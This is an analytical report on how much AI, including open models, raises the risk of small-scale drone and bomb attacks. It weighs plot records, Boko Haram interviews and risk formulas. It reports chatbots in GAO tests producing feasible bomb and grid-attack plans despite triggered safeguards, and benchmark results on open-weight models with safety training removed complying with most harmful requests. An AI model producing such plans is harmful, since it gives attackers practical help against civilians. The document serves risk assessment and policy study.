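Attackers have also used drones for reconnaissance and to smuggle weapons. Brenton Tarrant flew one over his targets before he murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. One of the two attempts to kill Donald Trump during the 2024 campaign also involved a reconnaissance drone. According to Dass, an Islamic State cell in Gujarat, India, received weapons carried across the border by drone, and the authorities disrupted the plot in November 2025.

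In the Christchurch attack, the deadliest of these, the killer shot his victims and used a drone only to gather information he might have obtained on foot. The attack belongs in a history of drones and terrorism, but counting it as a drone attack would greatly exaggerate the harm drones have done.

### What did AI do in these cases?

Violent actors have apparently done very little with AI-assisted drones so far. Paterson and Khalil list AI-assisted navigation among the technologies that make drones easier to misuse, but they report no AI in any of the domestic cases they recount. Dass reports none either. The White House charges, as Smyth and Tucker describe them, concern weapons, money, combat training and online chat groups.

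The conflict-zone record is harder to interpret because Haugstvedt did not record whether the drones used autonomy or AI. Witnesses may also call a long-range drone autonomous when it is only automatic, flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

None of the three studies (Haugstvedt; Paterson and Khalil; Dass) documents a confirmed attack in which a non-state actor's device itself selected the target. This is decent evidence that such attacks are uncommon, but much weaker evidence that none has happened. Haugstvedt relied on public reports and stopped at the end of 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI. The other two studies collected examples, mostly of plots that came to the attention of the police or English-language media. A device that explodes may also destroy evidence of what software it ran, and armed groups have reasons to exaggerate their technology.

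A closer example comes from a state, but it is also ambiguous. SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026) recounts a New York Times report in which Ukrainian officials said an AI-guided Russian drone killed three people when it hit a wall and exploded. "AI-guided" could mean that the software chose whom to attack, or only that it helped the drone reach a place a soldier had chosen. News reports about armed groups will have the same ambiguity unless investigators recover the device or its records.

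### The police warning of 2026

Much of the public alarm in the United States comes from sightings and seizures of drones whose operators may have meant no harm. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a Washington research organisation, warned about such incidents in its September 2026 report, *A Clear and Present Danger*. The report drew on a meeting of about 150 police leaders, officials and industry representatives and on questionnaires from 269 police agencies. Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police, supports the report's series.

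PERF's director, Chuck Wexler, compared the danger to the "failure of imagination" before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He had already written in PERF's *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026) that an attack in the United States was only a matter of time. But the September report also acknowledges that the country has not had even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere. According to SmarterArticles, the report contains surprisingly little about AI, mainly Wexler's observation from visits to Ukraine that AI now guides some drones there.

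The most dramatic figure is New York's 23,000 illicit drone flights a month. New York bans most take-offs and landings without a permit, so someone who films a sunset from a roof can add to the total. According to PERF's account of its May meeting, the figure comes from June and July of the previous year, when the weather is good for flying, so multiplying it by twelve would probably exaggerate the annual number. The National Football League's count of 2,800 violations over its games in a year is also a weak measure of danger, because it shows where people flew but not why.

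Counter Terror Business' *Looking up* separates reckless drone use from malicious use. Mike Torphy, an FBI official, made nearly the same distinction at PERF's meeting when he said that about 99.5% of the people the FBI encounters are "careless and clueless". This figure sounds rough, and it is skewed because careless people often fly drones that broadcast their identity, which makes them easy to find, while someone planning an attack would try to avoid the FBI. The remaining 0.5% are not all attackers, and may include smugglers, voyeurs or people who knowingly break the rules for a better photograph.

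Federal teams watched for drones at every American venue during the 2026 men's football World Cup. Putman (2026), in *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, reports that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the no-fly zones and seized over 700. These included 59 in Los Angeles over the tournament's 39 days, according to ABC7's *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup* (2026). PERF's report found no indication that any of the seized drones had been turned into a weapon.

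If the 700 were a random sample of drones near the stadiums, this result would put the armed share below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the sample was not random, since the teams seized fewer than half of the drones they detected, presumably the easiest to catch. The seizures still show that many intrusions can occur without any attack, so the number of intrusions alone is a poor measure of hostile intent.

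Even the legal record is unclear. Shepardson (2026), in *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites*, reported on 16 July that there had been several arrests. According to PERF's later report, nobody had been charged with a crime related to the drones' use. Both could be true, because an arrest doesn't always lead to a charge. According to SmarterArticles, at least one operator in the Dallas area has since reportedly faced federal charges.

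Wexler is right that the lack of an attack doesn't prove there is no threat. The White House case, if prosecutors prove it, would be much better evidence of a threat than the 700 seizures, because it involves people who allegedly wanted to kill. The World Cup figures mainly support the narrower worry that one hostile drone would be hard to notice among hundreds of harmless ones.

### Have plots risen sharply?

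Paterson and Khalil claim that the number of violent plots using drones "has increased sharply over the past five years". They give examples but no yearly count. Their examples include a 2020 incident at a Pennsylvania power station, which they attribute to far-right accelerationists. Adding that incident to the cases in the table, and excluding the Michigan case because its drone was only for surveillance, gives three attacks or plots from 2011 through 2020 and six from 2021 to mid-2026. The rate rose from about one every three years to about one a year.

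That would be a threefold rise, but the numbers are tiny and the examples were chosen to illustrate a growing threat. Adding three forgotten plots from the 2010s would halve the rise. Recent cases are also easier to find, because journalists now pay more attention to drones and may mention one they would once have ignored.

Foiled plots are especially hard to count because the police decide when to announce them and how to describe them, whereas attacks are usually public. The FBI disclosed in 2022 that it was tracking several domestic plots to arm drones, but Paterson and Khalil's list has no identifiable American case from 2021 or 2022. Undercover operations also complicate the count. In the 2011 Washington case, undercover FBI agents supplied the explosives, so nobody knows how far the plotter would have got without them.

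How steep the rise looks also depends on what counts as a drone plot. Dass includes a 14-year-old in Türkiye who had manuals on drones and bombs, and a plot in Indonesia against the Pope in which the drone's role was unclear. Including such cases will make the rise look steeper than counting only people who had a drone and planned to attack with it.

Drone sightings are weaker evidence than plots. In *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?*, Khan (2026) treats the rise in reported drones near US airports, from 320 in the first quarter of 2026 to 601 in the second, as a warning of a security crisis. But fewer people fly drones outdoors in winter, so comparing the same months in different years would be fairer. Some sightings are also mistaken. In June, a JetBlue pilot approaching New York reported a possible collision with a drone, but inspectors found no damage or other sign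 of one.

Detection has improved at the same time. The National Football League has required every stadium to have drone-detection equipment since 2021, so its recent totals can't be compared with earlier ones. Totals can also be too low because some drones go undetected. In 2026, the venue's software did not detect a drone hovering above a concert at the University of Tennessee's stadium. Commercial trackers have all of these problems. DroneSec's *Drone Incident Summary* (2026) combines trespass, smuggling, surveillance and strikes in one monthly total, and DroneSec could not determine whether anyone had been caught in 71% of the March incidents.

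Finally, far more people own drones than a decade ago. If ownership triples and the share of owners who plan violence stays the same, the number of plots will triple too. This would explain the increase and weaken the idea that extremists have developed a new enthusiasm for drones, though the additional plots would still be dangerous. Extremists might be using what everyone else uses, as they do with phones and cars.

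Drone plots in countries at peace have therefore probably increased, and the cluster of serious cases since 2024 is hard to explain by publicity alone. The evidence does not show that the increase was sharp. To test that, researchers would need a yearly count of drone plots that uses one definition and includes older cases, along with the total number of terrorist plots each year. If drones make up a growing share of all plots, attackers are changing their methods, but if the share is flat, police are probably just seeing more plots overall.

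## How much do open models lower the barriers?

AI has made it easier for violent people to get advice, and at least one insurgency has set up teams to ask AI for it. Nobody has measured whether this led to more attacks or deadlier ones. Most of the evidence concerns hosted chatbots, so it applies only indirectly to open models, which no company can monitor or withdraw. Open vision models give a builder a free component, but the builder still has to make it work inside a machine.

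### What former members of Boko Haram said

The fullest evidence on AI as an adviser comes from north-eastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist insurgency Boko Haram and published her study in July 2026. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement ended in 2024.

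Interviewees said both main factions had used AI for much of the practical work of fighting. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they used it to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, refine explosives, get advice on tactics and review attacks afterwards. Some interviewees said AI had helped them improve armed drones, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Many of the questions put to AI were more mundane. In Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich describes an "operational assistant" that helped with whatever problem came up.

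Foreign jihadists, including some with links to the Islamic State, came to the camps to train selected commanders, and one session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The factions also set up AI teams, which ASIS estimates at five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they sent questions to the team or a commander, who sent back answers. A group organised this way should lose less when one expert dies than the Islamic State did in Mosul.

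Juelich's findings are a problem for the sceptics. Broekaert and Clarke found mostly talk in the Islamic State's online networks, but commanders who learn in a camp leave little evidence online. Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation shares technical skills across its branches. However, Boko Haram is unusually adaptable, so other groups may have benefited less from the same training.

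The study can't show how much the advice helped, because Juelich did not measure its effect on the group's abilities. She relied on what former members remembered and chose to say, and commanders and specialists are the people most likely to have seen the AI at work. HSToday adds that she does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. But ASIS quotes a passage from the study in which several AI-assisted improvements together allow complex operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". The two statements may be compatible, but the second is much stronger, and interviews alone could hardly establish it.

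One former fighter's account shows why it is hard to tell how much AI helped. His faction sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and with the help of AI it learned that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. But the losses themselves may have taught the same lesson, and a competent officer could have given the same advice. The foreign trainers brought laptops and gave lessons in AI, but they presumably also had experience from other wars, so they may deserve some of the credit that former members gave to the chatbots.

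Attack figures don't settle the question either. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that attacks by the Islamic State's West Africa Province, one of the two factions, rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025. The AI training began in about 2023, so the timing is roughly consistent with AI having helped. But the faction was also using armed drones against army bases by 2025, and insurgencies surge for many reasons. Vision of Humanity reads the interviews as evidence that AI makes existing kinds of violence more efficient, and they don't seem to support a much stronger conclusion.

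The evidence is also old by AI standards. Most of the use that former members described dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since then. ASIS doubts this, citing a Future of Life Institute study that found the companies' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. The companies' claim and the study's finding could both be right, since safeguards can improve while commitments weaken.

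Finally, the study is weak evidence about open models. The tools former members named included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which are all hosted. They also named DeepSeek and Meta AI, whose makers have published open-weight models. But the AI teams managed accounts and paid subscriptions, which suggests they mostly used hosted services.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The investigators randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms produced a feasible plan in under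 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards on every platform, but these did not prevent the plans.

"Feasible" here means that the plans held up when the investigators verified the information through research and surveillance and consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander. This is a much better standard than asking whether a chatbot's answer sounds dangerous, but it is still a judgement about a written plan.

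GAO also found that the chatbots provided no new information but combined existing material into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, the time saved matters most for impatient or disorganised people, who might otherwise have given up. But the tests that GAO describes all used AI, so "weeks or months" appears to be an estimate of how long unaided planning takes. To measure uplift, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators planning the same attacks with a search engine.

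Four successes in four tests are also limited evidence of how reliably chatbots produce such plans. If chatbots produced them only half the time, there would still be a one-in-sixteen chance that all four tests succeeded. The users were professional investigators, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with a user's experience. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

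### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Neither Juelich nor GAO compared open models with hosted ones. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit organisation, included both in its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and allowed no follow-up questions. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), published in July, gives these results:

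| Measure | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | 57% |
| Opening refusal, followed by the content anyway | 15% |
| Usable uplift beyond what a web search easily finds | About a third |

The last row overlaps with the others because it grades how useful a response was. If full refusals gave no uplift, roughly three-quarters of the other responses gave some. Tech Against Terrorism warns that a refusal rate is not a safety rating, since one severe answer may matter more than many trivial ones.

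The organisation calls its results a "deliberately conservative floor" because it used single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it had identified. The description is fair for how often models comply, since a real user can keep asking. It is less clearly fair for uplift, because graders can judge whether a text contains more than a web search would find, but not whether a frightened or careless reader could use it.

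An average over 27 models could also mislead in the other direction, because attackers can choose which model to use. Juelich made this point to the Washington Examiner, saying that society is only as strong as the company with the weakest safeguards.

Open and closed models were mixed in the safety ranking, and Falcon3, an open-weight model, ranked safest alongside the hosted Claude. The more serious problem is that people can remove an open-weight model's safety training after release. Two models modified this way complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

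How much these altered models help an attacker depends on how well the safeguards on hosted models work. In spring 2026, a determined user could apparently get a plan from any of four leading chatbots, so an altered open model would have added little except privacy. If hosted safeguards have improved since then, altered models now add more. They could become the main source of dangerous advice simply because hosted models got safer. A shortage of open models is unlikely to limit their use. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, although many of these are presumably small, outdated or near copies of one another.

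### Why a usable answer is not a successful attack

Good advice removes only some of the obstacles. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack requires a sound plan, the right materials, competent assembly, successful testing and steady execution, and that an untrained person has an even chance at each:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

If AI makes the plan perfect and changes nothing else, the chance of success doubles to about 6%. If AI also raises the chances of competent assembly and successful testing to 70% each, the chance of success doubles again, to about 12%. In this example, help with troubleshooting improves the odds by about the same factor as a perfect plan. This fits the accounts of former Boko Haram members, who described a great deal of troubleshooting to Juelich. The true figures could be quite different because real steps are not independent, since someone who plans badly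 will probably also test badly.

Advice can also be wrong. GAO had a bomb squad commander to check its plans, but a lone attacker has no such expert, and beginners are least able to spot a mistake. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." This may be true for an organisation with experienced members who can recognise a bad answer, but a beginner who trusts one may still get hurt.

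Real cases show that attackers use AI, but it is less clear how much it helps them. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded over 30 publicly known cases of violent extremists and mass attackers getting practical help from AI, and links these cases to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause those deaths. According to ABC News, authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, but people committed mass shootings long before chatbots existed.

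Even with a detailed police file, it can be hard to tell how much a chatbot helped an attacker beyond what other sources offered. CSIS recounts a case in which Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned how to make a device from both YouTube and ChatGPT. ChatGPT added almost nothing if the videos would have been enough, but it could have been decisive if he needed it to explain what he had watched. Prosecutors have no reason to settle this in a charge sheet, because the law doesn't require them to prove where he would have learned otherwise.

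CSIS expects AI to bring "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", with no dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks. This seems reasonable for individuals. But CSIS also notes that small gains add up for an organisation that attacks every week, and Boko Haram's factions are closer to this case than to that of an individual.

### Open software inside a device

When AI is a component of a machine, the quality of its answers matters less than whether the software works in that particular machine. Righetti and Boulanin argue that the risk from open robotics work depends on its maturity and on how much expertise someone needs to reuse it for harm. A theoretical paper is less "misuse ready" than a finished software package because somebody still has to turn the theory into something that runs. The risk also depends on what the work does. They rate drone flight software as riskier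 than an open-source surgical robot, which could also hurt someone, because misuse is more likely and a drone can carry the harm elsewhere.

Righetti and Boulanin point out that without proper testing and documentation, even people with technical expertise may struggle to reuse other people's published data and algorithms. This seems to conflict with their claim that do-it-yourself mobile weapons are within reach of any motivated person. The two claims are consistent if the weapons within easy reach are those that use only mature components, such as a commercial drone with a human pilot.

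Vision models are more mature than the systems around them. Software that finds people or cars in an image is well documented, and many programmers use it. The connection between a model's output and a machine's actions is usually specific to that machine, and somebody has to make it reliable. A video of software drawing boxes around pedestrians therefore shows only part of what a working device would need.

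Paterson and Khalil similarly argue in a Lowy Institute brief that drones have become easy to buy, but autonomy still requires coding skill, testing and specialist knowledge. Of these three, coding skill looks the easiest for AI to supply.

The best evidence for this comes from Yemen. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a cell in the north of the country had used its Claude chatbot in three programmes to develop guided rockets and missiles. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) reports that the cell used Claude to develop software that would otherwise have required a team of engineers. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reports that the users tested a guided rocket and the test failed. Anthropic said they had not fielded an operational device.

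These weapons were much larger than those relevant to small-scale misuse, and the users lived in territory controlled by a movement with a long-range drone programme. Still, the case separates the computer work from getting a weapon to function, two barriers that usually occur together. AI seems to have done some of the engineers' computer work, but the project still failed in testing, possibly for reasons unrelated to the software. Anthropic also knows more about the conversations than about events in Yemen, so it could have missed a later success.

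Anthropic found the cell because Claude is a hosted model. If the users had run an open model, outsiders might have learned only that a rocket had failed, or nothing at all. An open model could therefore help an attacker avoid detection even if it wrote worse code.

Testing is a more lasting obstacle than coding. A programmer can run ordinary software a hundred times in an afternoon to find faults, but a machine that moves through the world behaves differently in rain, glare or an unfamiliar street, and each failed test may damage equipment or attract a witness. If some groups will accept crude targeting, as Fishman argues, their software has to meet a lower standard, but it still has to work during the attack.

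### What experience in Ukraine shows

People who think these obstacles are overstated often point to Ukraine, where soldiers have turned commercial drones into weapons on an enormous scale. Righetti and Boulanin attribute this mainly to the falling price of drones, and partly to 3D printing and open software and hardware. The drone industry already worked with human pilots before AI was added.

Machine vision has clearly become useful in war. Vision of Humanity reports that systems that select targets autonomously, now used in conflicts such as Ukraine, have cut the time from identifying a target to firing to as little as five seconds. With cruise missiles in the 1990s, it took about a day. These figures don't measure how often the systems choose the wrong target.

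The war therefore shows that armies can make machine vision work on fairly cheap aircraft, but not that a lone attacker could. Ukraine and Russia have factories and software companies working on the problem, and years of combat footage to train and correct their models. Their units can test drones without risking arrest, lose dozens to a bad design, report what went wrong and receive a better version. An army can also tolerate a high failure rate because it has more drones, whereas a lone attacker may have only one device and one chance to use it.

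Large organisations fall somewhere between the two. A cartel can afford to lose equipment, and GI-TOC's reports of a cartel member training in Ukraine suggest one way it could gain military experience. Piloting skill probably transfers most easily, because a person can bring it home more readily than training data or a test programme.

The gap could narrow over time. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that terrorists and criminals usually lag behind national militaries, and followers don't have to repeat all of the leaders' work. By Righetti and Boulanin's reasoning, every army that tests a tool makes it more mature, and if the finished tool then reaches the open market, a buyer needs less expertise than its developers did. A lone attacker who could never have produced the software might then be able to use it. The war in Ukraine may therefore be a reasonable guide to which functions will eventually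 become ordinary products, though it is a poor guide to what a lone attacker can do now.

### General-purpose models that control robots

Newer open models that work across many kinds of robot could reduce the need for specialist knowledge. Righetti and Boulanin warn that these models are becoming more "misuse-ready" because they require less engineering for each new machine.

Such models still have to work on real machines. A model that controls a simulated robot well has not had to cope with worn or broken parts, and doing set tasks indoors is a different problem from flying a drone outdoors.

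If open-weight models overcame these difficulties and took instructions in plain language, someone could direct a robot without knowing much about robotics, and no company would see the instructions. How soon this might happen is uncertain.

### The barriers outside software

Even with perfect software, an attacker would still have to obtain the machine and whatever makes it dangerous, combine them without getting hurt, and find somewhere to test the result. These steps take money and time, and they give suppliers, neighbours and police a chance to notice. An attacker who brings in helpers has to trust them. The device must then work despite the weather, crowds and security at the site, and the attacker has to go through with the attack under stress.

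CSIS argues that AI may improve planning but doesn't replace the organisation, financing and real-world experience that advanced operations require. Armed groups that hold territory and large criminal organisations already have much of this, so better software could help them fairly quickly. A lone attacker or a person with a grudge usually has very little of it, and would still lack most of it even with the best model available.

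## How can the risk be estimated?

The expected harm from small-scale physical misuse depends on how many people want to hurt someone, how often they try a given method, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Most of these numbers are guesses, but breaking the estimate down this way helps analysts work out which guesses matter most. Analysts often leave out what the attackers would have done without the AI, and including it can turn an apparent increase in harm into a decrease.

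### The expected-harm formula

For one type of actor and one method of attack:

expected yearly harm = N × a × s × h

N is the number of people with intent, a is the chance that one of them attempts this method in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm of a success. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition from the EU AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. "Combination" doesn't have to mean multiplication, but multiplying N, a, s and h gives the average yearly harm over a long run of similar years, which is easy to interpret.

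N × a is the rate of attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits this rate in much the same way, into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones attack more often.

Analysts should do the calculation separately for each type of actor and add the results, because every term has a different value for a cartel than for a man with a grudge. For organisations, N is the number of groups, and a is the average number of attempts each group makes per year, which can be well above one.

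| Actor | What N counts | Best evidence | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed group with territory | Groups | Records of drone attacks in wars | What AI contributed |
| Criminal organisation | Groups | Incident data from Mexico | Which group was responsible |
| Small ideological cell | Cells | Known plots | Plots that nobody discovered |
| Lone attacker | People | Known plots | Number of people with intent |
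| State-directed person | People | A few arrests | Nearly everything |
| Aggrieved person | People | Almost none | Nearly everything |

Nobody has a count of N for individuals. The Combating Terrorism Center's review found at least nine instruments for assessing individual violent extremists. In 2021, Spanish prisons tried one with 63 indicators on 582 inmates. These tools help officials judge people they already know about, but don't estimate how many others there are.

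The product N × a is easier to estimate than either term alone, because each attempt is an event that somebody might record. Known drone plots in countries at peace average about one a year. There are no confirmed attacks in which a non-state actor's device chose its own target. If the true rate of such attacks were 0.3 a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years, so ten years without one would suggest a rate below about 0.3. But this assumes complete records and a constant rate. Neither is likely for a technology that is improving quickly and may leave no trace, so the real limit is higher.

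The chance of success depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose police stop eight of ten plots, the other two are launched, and one of those hurts somebody. The success rate is 10% if every plot counts as an attempt and 50% if only launches count. Either definition works if the analyst uses it for both the number of attempts (a) and the chance of success (s). About half of the recorded drone attacks by armed groups reached their targets, but those were launches in wars, so multiplying that figure by a count of domestic plots would greatly overstate the harm.

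A similar mistake is possible with h. The average of 0.79 deaths per attack in the conflict data may include attacks that failed, so multiplying it by a success rate could count the failures twice.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 people in a country want to hurt others, and each year 2% of them attempt a drone attack. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success kills or injures three people on average.

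Before AI: 200 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 3 = 1.2 casualties a year

An AI model then makes the method both more popular and more reliable. Twice as many people try it, and 15% of attempts succeed.

With AI: 200 × 0.04 × 0.15 × 3 = 3.6 casualties a year

Drone attacks now cause 2.4 more casualties a year. Of these, 0.6 come from the four attempts that would have happened anyway, because they now succeed more often, and 1.8 come from the four extra attempts.

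Total harm rises by 2.4 only if the four extra attackers would otherwise have done nothing. Suppose instead that all four would have used an older method, with a 0.3 chance of success and an average harm of 4:

4 × 0.3 × 4 = 4.8 casualties a year

Those attacks no longer happen, so the net change in harm is 2.4 − 4.8 = −2.4. The country is safer even though AI has tripled the harm from drones. If only two of the four would have used the older method, the net change is zero.

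| Extra attackers who would have used the older method | Harm added | Harm displaced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 0 | +2.4 |
| Two of four | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| All four | 2.4 | 4.8 | −2.4 |

Whether the risk has risen at all can therefore depend on substitution. A count of drone attacks cannot reveal substitution, because all three rows would produce the same headlines about a doubling of attempts.

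This result offers little reassurance because it depends on the older method being deadlier and on attackers being willing to swap a better method for a worse one. Some might do so because they are fascinated by technology or hope to escape, but a competent group would presumably switch because the new method suited its aims better. If AI also raised the average harm of a successful attack from 3 to 8 casualties, drone attacks would cause 9.6 casualties a year, and the net change would be +3.6 even if all four had switched.

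Attackers can also combine drones with guns, as in the alleged White House plot, and then the drones displace nothing.

HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms*, which generally warns about drones, also argues that threat assessments should compare them with other tactics, since "novel does not mean better". The comparison will differ between actors. Where guns are easy to get, a lone attacker who chooses a drone has probably chosen it over a gun, so the drone attack likely replaces a shooting. Someone too frightened to attack face to face may have had no real alternative, in which case any harm they do with a drone is additional. No source gives the share of drone plotters in each group. Interviewing convicted plotters might help, although they have reasons to play down what else they would have done.

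### How wrong could the answer be?

Multiplying the four terms also multiplies their errors. If each term could be too high or too low by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of about nine. The example's estimate of 1.2 casualties would then become a range of about 0.1 to 11.

The change due to AI is easier to estimate than the total. N and h are the same before and after in the example, so they cancel when one result is divided by the other:

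(0.04 ÷ 0.02) × (0.15 ÷ 0.10) = 3

If the estimates of a and s are good, an analyst can say that harm from this method has tripled without knowing how many people have intent. Uplift studies could measure the change in s. The change in a is harder to measure, because an experiment can test whether volunteers complete a task but not whether violent people would want to attempt it.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk research organisation, use a more elaborate version of the same approach. They choose a scenario, break it into steps, and use historical cases to estimate the harm without AI. Experts then judge how each term would change if attackers had a model that could pass a particular benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). A computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which produces a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

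SaferAI has so far applied the method mainly to cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found that AI raised the estimated risk in seven of nine scenarios, with all four terms contributing to the increase, but it advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Estimates of small-scale physical misuse should be treated with even more caution, because drone plots are much rarer than cybercrime and less well recorded.

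Using the method for devices would also require benchmarks that test whether a machine built around a vision model works. The model's score on a set of photographs doesn't measure this.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American homeland security agencies have long used a shorter formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm from a successful attack. In the terms above, threat corresponds to N × a, vulnerability to s and consequence to h. The main difference is that agencies usually calculate the product of the three for a place or a piece of infrastructure, to decide what to protect.

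The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objects in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the three factors aren't independent. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker might look for the weakest building. If one venue improves its defences, its vulnerability falls, but an attacker may go somewhere else or change method. An agency that lowers one number and leaves the others unchanged will therefore overstate the improvement in safety. Cox adds that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that ranking sites by score does not give the best way to divide a budget among them.

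Ignoring a correlation between the chance of an attack and its chance of success can cause a large error. Suppose a site is well guarded on half of all days, when an attack has a 10% chance of success, and poorly guarded on the other half, when the chance is 50%. Nobody attacks on well-guarded days, and the chance of an attack on a poorly guarded day is 2%. Multiplying the average chance of an attack by the average chance of success gives 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3% a day. The true chance of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.5% a day, two-thirds higher, because the attacks come when they are most likely to work.

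Brown and Cox (2011) further argue, in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, that ranking attacks by likelihood can change which attack occurs. The same expert estimates could prove wrong if an attacker knows which attacks defenders consider most likely and avoids them, or right if an attacker is unsure what will work and copies the top-ranked attack.

Their main example works even if the attacker knows nothing about the defenders' analysis. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Without defences, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defenders can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B is more likely to succeed, so the obvious choice is to protect heavily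 against it.

But suppose the attacker can investigate before choosing. If research shows that B would fail, the attacker switches to A. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out first | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

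The obvious choice is best only against an attacker who learns nothing. Defenders who don't know what the attacker can learn would do better to split their protection, because the worst outcome is then much less severe. The death tolls here are much larger than in small-scale attacks, but the same reasoning would hold if they were all divided by 100,000.

Cox instead proposes a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response does the least harm. When the defender does not know what information the attacker has, Brown and Cox recommend using a set of possible attack probabilities and choosing the defence that limits the worst expected loss.

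The Combating Terrorism Center's review replies that this kind of criticism assumes attackers know how analysts assign probabilities, and would imply that nobody should calculate probabilities at all. It prefers Bayesian methods, in which an analyst starts with an explicit guess and revises it as evidence arrives. The reply is fair for cases where attackers react to the defenders' ranking, but it doesn't address the two-plan example, in which the attacker investigates the plans and never sees the ranking. A Bayesian analyst could handle that case too, but only by modelling what the attacker might learn.

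The review's doubts about game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, are stronger. Such models often assume that attackers are fully rational and well informed, and an analyst may solve the wrong game. For small-scale misuse, the right approach probably depends on the actor. A cartel that loses drones to a new defence will try something else, so Cox's objection applies fully. A lone attacker who uses whatever is at hand and has no time to investigate adapts much less, so the simple formula may work reasonably well.

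### What a risk matrix leaves out

Organisations that can't estimate probabilities often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Righetti and Boulanin offer one to robotics researchers who are deciding whether to publish their work. Each side runs from 1 to 3, and the user multiplies the two scores:

| | Severity low (1) | Severity medium (2) | Severity high (3) |
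|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood low (1) | Low (1) | Low (2) | Medium (3) |
| Likelihood medium (2) | Low (2) | Medium (4) | High (6) |
| Likelihood high (3) | Medium (3) | High (6) | High (9) |

To judge likelihood, they suggest considering how mature the work is, how its creators distribute it and what audience it suits. For severity, they suggest asking who or what would suffer, whether the harm would be local or widespread, and whether it would follow directly from the misuse.

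The key that accompanies the matrix defines 1 to 3 as low risk, 4 to 6 as medium and 6 to 9 as high, so its bands overlap at 6. A score of 3 is low in the key but medium in the grid, and a score of 6 is high in the grid but either medium or high in the key. These two scores fill four of the nine cells, and the label determines the response. Low risk may need no action, medium risk requires measures to reduce it, and high risk requires drastic reduction or avoidance.

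Suppose a researcher wants to publish software that helps a drone follow moving objects. If she thinks misuse is likely but would hurt only a few people at a time, she might score it 3 for likelihood and 1 for severity, which gives a result of 3. By the key, she may be able to publish without doing anything to reduce the risk, but by the grid, the risk is medium and she has to reduce it. Small-scale misuse will often fall in this cell. Bands of 1–2, 3–4 and 6–9 would remove the contradiction. Since the matrix is only an example, the error doesn't weaken the paper's wider case for assessing risk before publication.

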